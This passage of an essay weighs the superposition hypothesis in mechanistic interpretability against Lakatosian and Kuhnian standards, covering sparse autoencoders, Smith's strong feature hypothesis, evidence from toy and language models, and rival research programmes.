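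Theorists proposed computation with sparse combinations of neurons in 2024, before anyone saw the result, so this part of the programme made a prediction. The result only partly matches it, because the theory concerns logical functions and the network computed ReLUs. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three experimental papers, so the main criticism of the original example came from inside the programme. The experiments show that training can produce computation in superposition, but only when the loss penalizes large errors more than usual. Language models are trained with yet another loss, and nobody has shown which of the two toy cases they resemble.

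Evidence from language models is indirect. Theory suggests that a network computing in superposition must keep removing interference, and that this should make its feature directions special. To look for this, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a disturbance to an activation by its amounts cᵢ along candidate feature directions and models the network's response as a function of

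(Σ |cᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

If the directions are perpendicular and p is 2, only the length of the disturbance matters. If p is 4, a disturbance of length 1 along a single direction scores 1, while one of the same length spread evenly over 100 directions scores 0.32. The measured p was above 2 for three kinds of candidate direction, and the result for one kind held in six language models. This is good evidence that the models treat some directions differently from others. But a network with fewer features than dimensions could also do this, so the evidence supports superposition only when combined with the theory of error correction.

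Counting dimensions cannot settle the question either. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) proves that if at most k features are active at once, 2k coordinates can hold every pairwise combination of features, each readable with a single threshold unit, without giving the features linear directions. A layer with far fewer dimensions than features is therefore compatible with several mechanisms. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accordingly treats the dispute as being about how a trained network decodes what it has stored.

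### Results in toy networks and in larger ones

| Prediction | Toy networks | Larger trained networks | Another possible source of the larger networks' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks exploit interference | Confirmed | Partly confirmed in image classifiers, not tested in language models | Class scores read from few dimensions must move together |
| Loss falls as 1/width | Confirmed with strong superposition | Exponent of 0.91 in language models | Added depth, or averaging of noise |
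| Mixture-of-experts models have less superposition | Confirmed | Less polysemantic neurons in language models, overlap not measured | Each expert sees a narrower range of text |
| Networks compute more functions than they have neurons | Confirmed for losses that punish large errors | Indirect signs of error correction in language models | Special directions without superposition |

In toy networks, all three premises of the theory reading hold. The experimenters decide what the features are before training, so the results can contradict their predictions, and sometimes have. In language models, researchers always measure something easier to observe than the features themselves, such as tokens, neurons or SAE error. *Case Study*, a web page that grades the evidence for superposition, finds a similar gap in experiments that remove features. In toy models, removing feature A harms performance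 on task A but not task B, and removing feature B does the reverse. In real models, researchers have shown only that removing a feature harms performance on related inputs.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2024 essay that much work on SAEs relies on an assumption few people would defend openly. Smith's "strong feature hypothesis" holds that a network represents everything it uses as linear directions and that each direction stands for one simple concept. If both claims were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe what a network computes. Smith did not object to superposition itself and accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but disputed the assumption that they represent everything this way.

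One argument is that "dog" seems simple but could equally be a compound of all the breeds, and there is no obvious reason why a network should have a feature for "dog", for "greyhound" or for both. Another concerns features that describe neither the input nor the output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and somebody who saw only the texts on which the counter was active would struggle to work out what it was for. Both arguments are reasons to doubt that features will be easy to label, but neither contradicts the core claim, because directions can outnumber dimensions whether or not people understand them.

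The most serious argument, which Smith took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can have knowledge without storing it anywhere in particular. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many possible continuations favoured it. The program contains the decision, but perhaps no representation of the reason for it. Not all knowledge can be explicitly represented, because a system must also be able to use its representations, and if that ability were itself represented, the system would need a further ability to use that representation. If a language model also holds much of its knowledge without explicit representations, superposition could be true of the features it does have and still explain only part of the model. Olah's estimate of how many features SAEs miss could then be far too high.

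In the discussion below the essay, readers asked what could count against the hypothesis. Smith answered that a structure that had a clear function in the network but did not fit the feature model would be strong evidence against it, and gave circular features as a counterexample to the one-dimensional version. Somebody could restate the circles in terms of the original hypothesis by adding "a lot of epicycles", the small extra circles Ptolemy used to match the planets' motions, but Smith thought such additions would be evidence against independent one-dimensional features. The greater difficulty was that researchers had often left the hypothesis vague, which made it hard to disprove.

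A reader then suggested that the layers of neurons in any language model were already a counterexample, since they are nonlinear. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. Smith said the view inherited from the 2022 paper was that these layers approximately manipulate linear features and that anything else they do is a kind of noise. If researchers can call everything that doesn't fit noise, no observation can count against the hypothesis.

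The charge of ad hoc adjustment is only partly fair to Olah's redefinition, because the redefinition still rules out the magnitude codes that small recurrent networks have been found to use. The charge is more convincing against the claim that models represent more features than they have dimensions, since nobody has committed to a rule for counting a language model's features.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have been bolder and that researchers had since come to value SAEs more as exploratory tools than as a way to find a model's true variables. For SAEs, at least, this is a shift from the theory reading to the lens reading.

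### Whether superposition was to be expected

Another objection accepts that language models represent more things than they have dimensions but denies that this is a discovery. In the online discussion *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, one participant points out that language models could not work if they represented only one thing per dimension. Llama 3 8B, for instance, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using activations with 4,096 dimensions. The participant sees no strong evidence for any more specific claim about large models.

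Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the first makes it more probable. If every reasonable view of neural networks implies that they represent more things than they have dimensions, observing this doesn't favour any view over the others. Defenders of the superposition hypothesis can reply that the alternative was once a serious option, since interpretability researchers had hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time. Objectors can answer that those researchers had raised that possibility themselves, and that the default guess was always that networks would be hard to understand.

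The objection succeeds against the bare claim that features outnumber dimensions, but it is weaker against the combination of claims that researchers actually used. Nobody could infer from a model's vocabulary that its activations would be approximately sparse sums, or that a network trained only to reconstruct them would find directions for the Golden Gate Bridge. Smith, a critic, regarded this as a real success because the 2022 paper gave a theoretical reason to expect something like an SAE to work before anybody had shown that it did. Yet that success tests sparsity and additivity much more than it tests whether features outnumber dimensions, a claim that distinguishes superposition from an ordinary linear code but that people would have believed anyway.

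### Valid assumptions and useful ones

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) discusses how to divide networks into more interpretable parts, an open problem from a 2025 review by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. The answer depends on whether the assumptions behind a method are valid or merely useful. A description can be useful without being true. For example, an SAE that helps somebody find a fault in a model has been useful even if another SAE would have divided the same activations differently.

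Olah replies to such criticism that an imperfect frame can still be productive. History offers some support, since people built steam engines before thermodynamics and used vaccines before germ theory, as elsiejang1 notes in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*. The computation dispute is an example from within the field, since a doubtful toy model led to a better one within about 18 months.

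This reply gives a reason to work with superposition, not to believe it, which is Laudan's distinction between pursuing a research tradition and accepting it. A pure lens would also fail to meet the standard that some interpretability researchers set themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites several recent calls for claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

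Looking for a worrying feature requires only that some important things correspond to directions, but the plan to list every feature as a safety check requires a strong form of superposition to be true as a theory. Such a list could also miss some goals. In Smith's example, many animals act as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, through a large set of separate behaviours, without representing that goal anywhere.

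### Rival programmes

Lakatos would drop a programme only for a rival that explains the programme's successes and predicts more. Three candidates have appeared during the disputes about SAEs.

Accounts that treat features as manifolds handle continuous concepts better than accounts that treat them as single directions. But the current versions still add the manifolds together, so they replace superposition only if its core includes the claim that features are one-dimensional. They have not yet produced a prediction about scaling or adversarial attacks that differs from those of ordinary superposition.

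Weight decomposition is a more independent programme, and SAEs have never matched its nearly constant count of components. But it still depends on superposition for its test cases. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests its method on a variant of the 2022 toy network and on the compressed-computation network of Braun and colleagues. The paper's researchers were at first unsure whether the second network's output weights contained one mechanism for each input or a single mechanism for all of them. The programme also includes no claim about how loss depends on width.

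The remaining candidate attributes polysemantic neurons to rotated features or the training objective rather than to a shortage of dimensions. It accounts for the observation that superposition was first meant to explain, and it can accommodate Herbst and colleagues' results on experts. But it gives no reason to expect that attacks will stop succeeding once a layer has as many dimensions as classes, or that loss will fall as 1/width.

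None of the three accounts both explains all of superposition's successes and predicts more, so by Lakatos's standard researchers don't have to abandon superposition. They have better reason to abandon particular claims. For instance, polysemantic neurons are now weak evidence for superposition, because the last account explains them with fewer assumptions.

### Paradigms and exemplars

Some researchers have judged the field by the ideas of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared framework that determines which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. Anomalies accumulate until some cause a crisis, and a new paradigm may then replace the old one. Before a field has its first paradigm, its members disagree about fundamentals.

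The essay *mech interp lacks good paradigms* assesses whether superposition is a good paradigm, partly by whether later work can easily build on it and whether attempts to check its premises lead to informative experiments. It calls the superposition and linear representation hypotheses "not sufficiently rigorous to serve as building blocks for theory". That criticism is fair for the claims about language models, since researchers still disagree about what a feature is. But superposition has led to many informative experiments, which is one of the essay's own tests, so the criticism is less fair by that test.

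Kuhn also used "paradigm" in a narrower sense, to mean an exemplar, a solved problem that others learn from and imitate. The 2022 toy network fits this description well. Liu and colleagues changed its feature frequencies to study scaling, Chaudhari and colleagues divided it into experts, and Gorton and Lewis ran adversarial attacks on it. Each group studied a new question by varying the same small problem, which a Kuhnian would recognise as normal science. The two readings differ on whether the solutions are true of anything beyond the exemplar, which Kuhn's account does not address.

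One programme can contain both a theory of toy networks and a lens for large ones, because its supporters can commit to more in advance about the toy networks. The claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions has definite consequences once somebody supplies the features. The theory's success in toy networks gives some reason to use the lens on large ones, but it cannot make the lens testable there.

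Liu and colleagues' work falls between the two, because a language model's vocabulary is a list of features that nobody can change afterwards. Researchers could extend this approach beyond tokens by training language models of several widths, with the same number of layers, on text about an invented world with 20,000 people, and deciding before training that each person counts as one feature. Superposition predicts that the model uses a direction for every person, that it confuses two people more often when their directions overlap more than their shared traits would explain, and that these confusions become rarer as the model gets wider. If the model answered questions about all 20,000 people but interventions found no separate directions for most of them, Smith's account would fit the result better. Defenders of superposition could not then save their prediction by choosing a different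 list of features.
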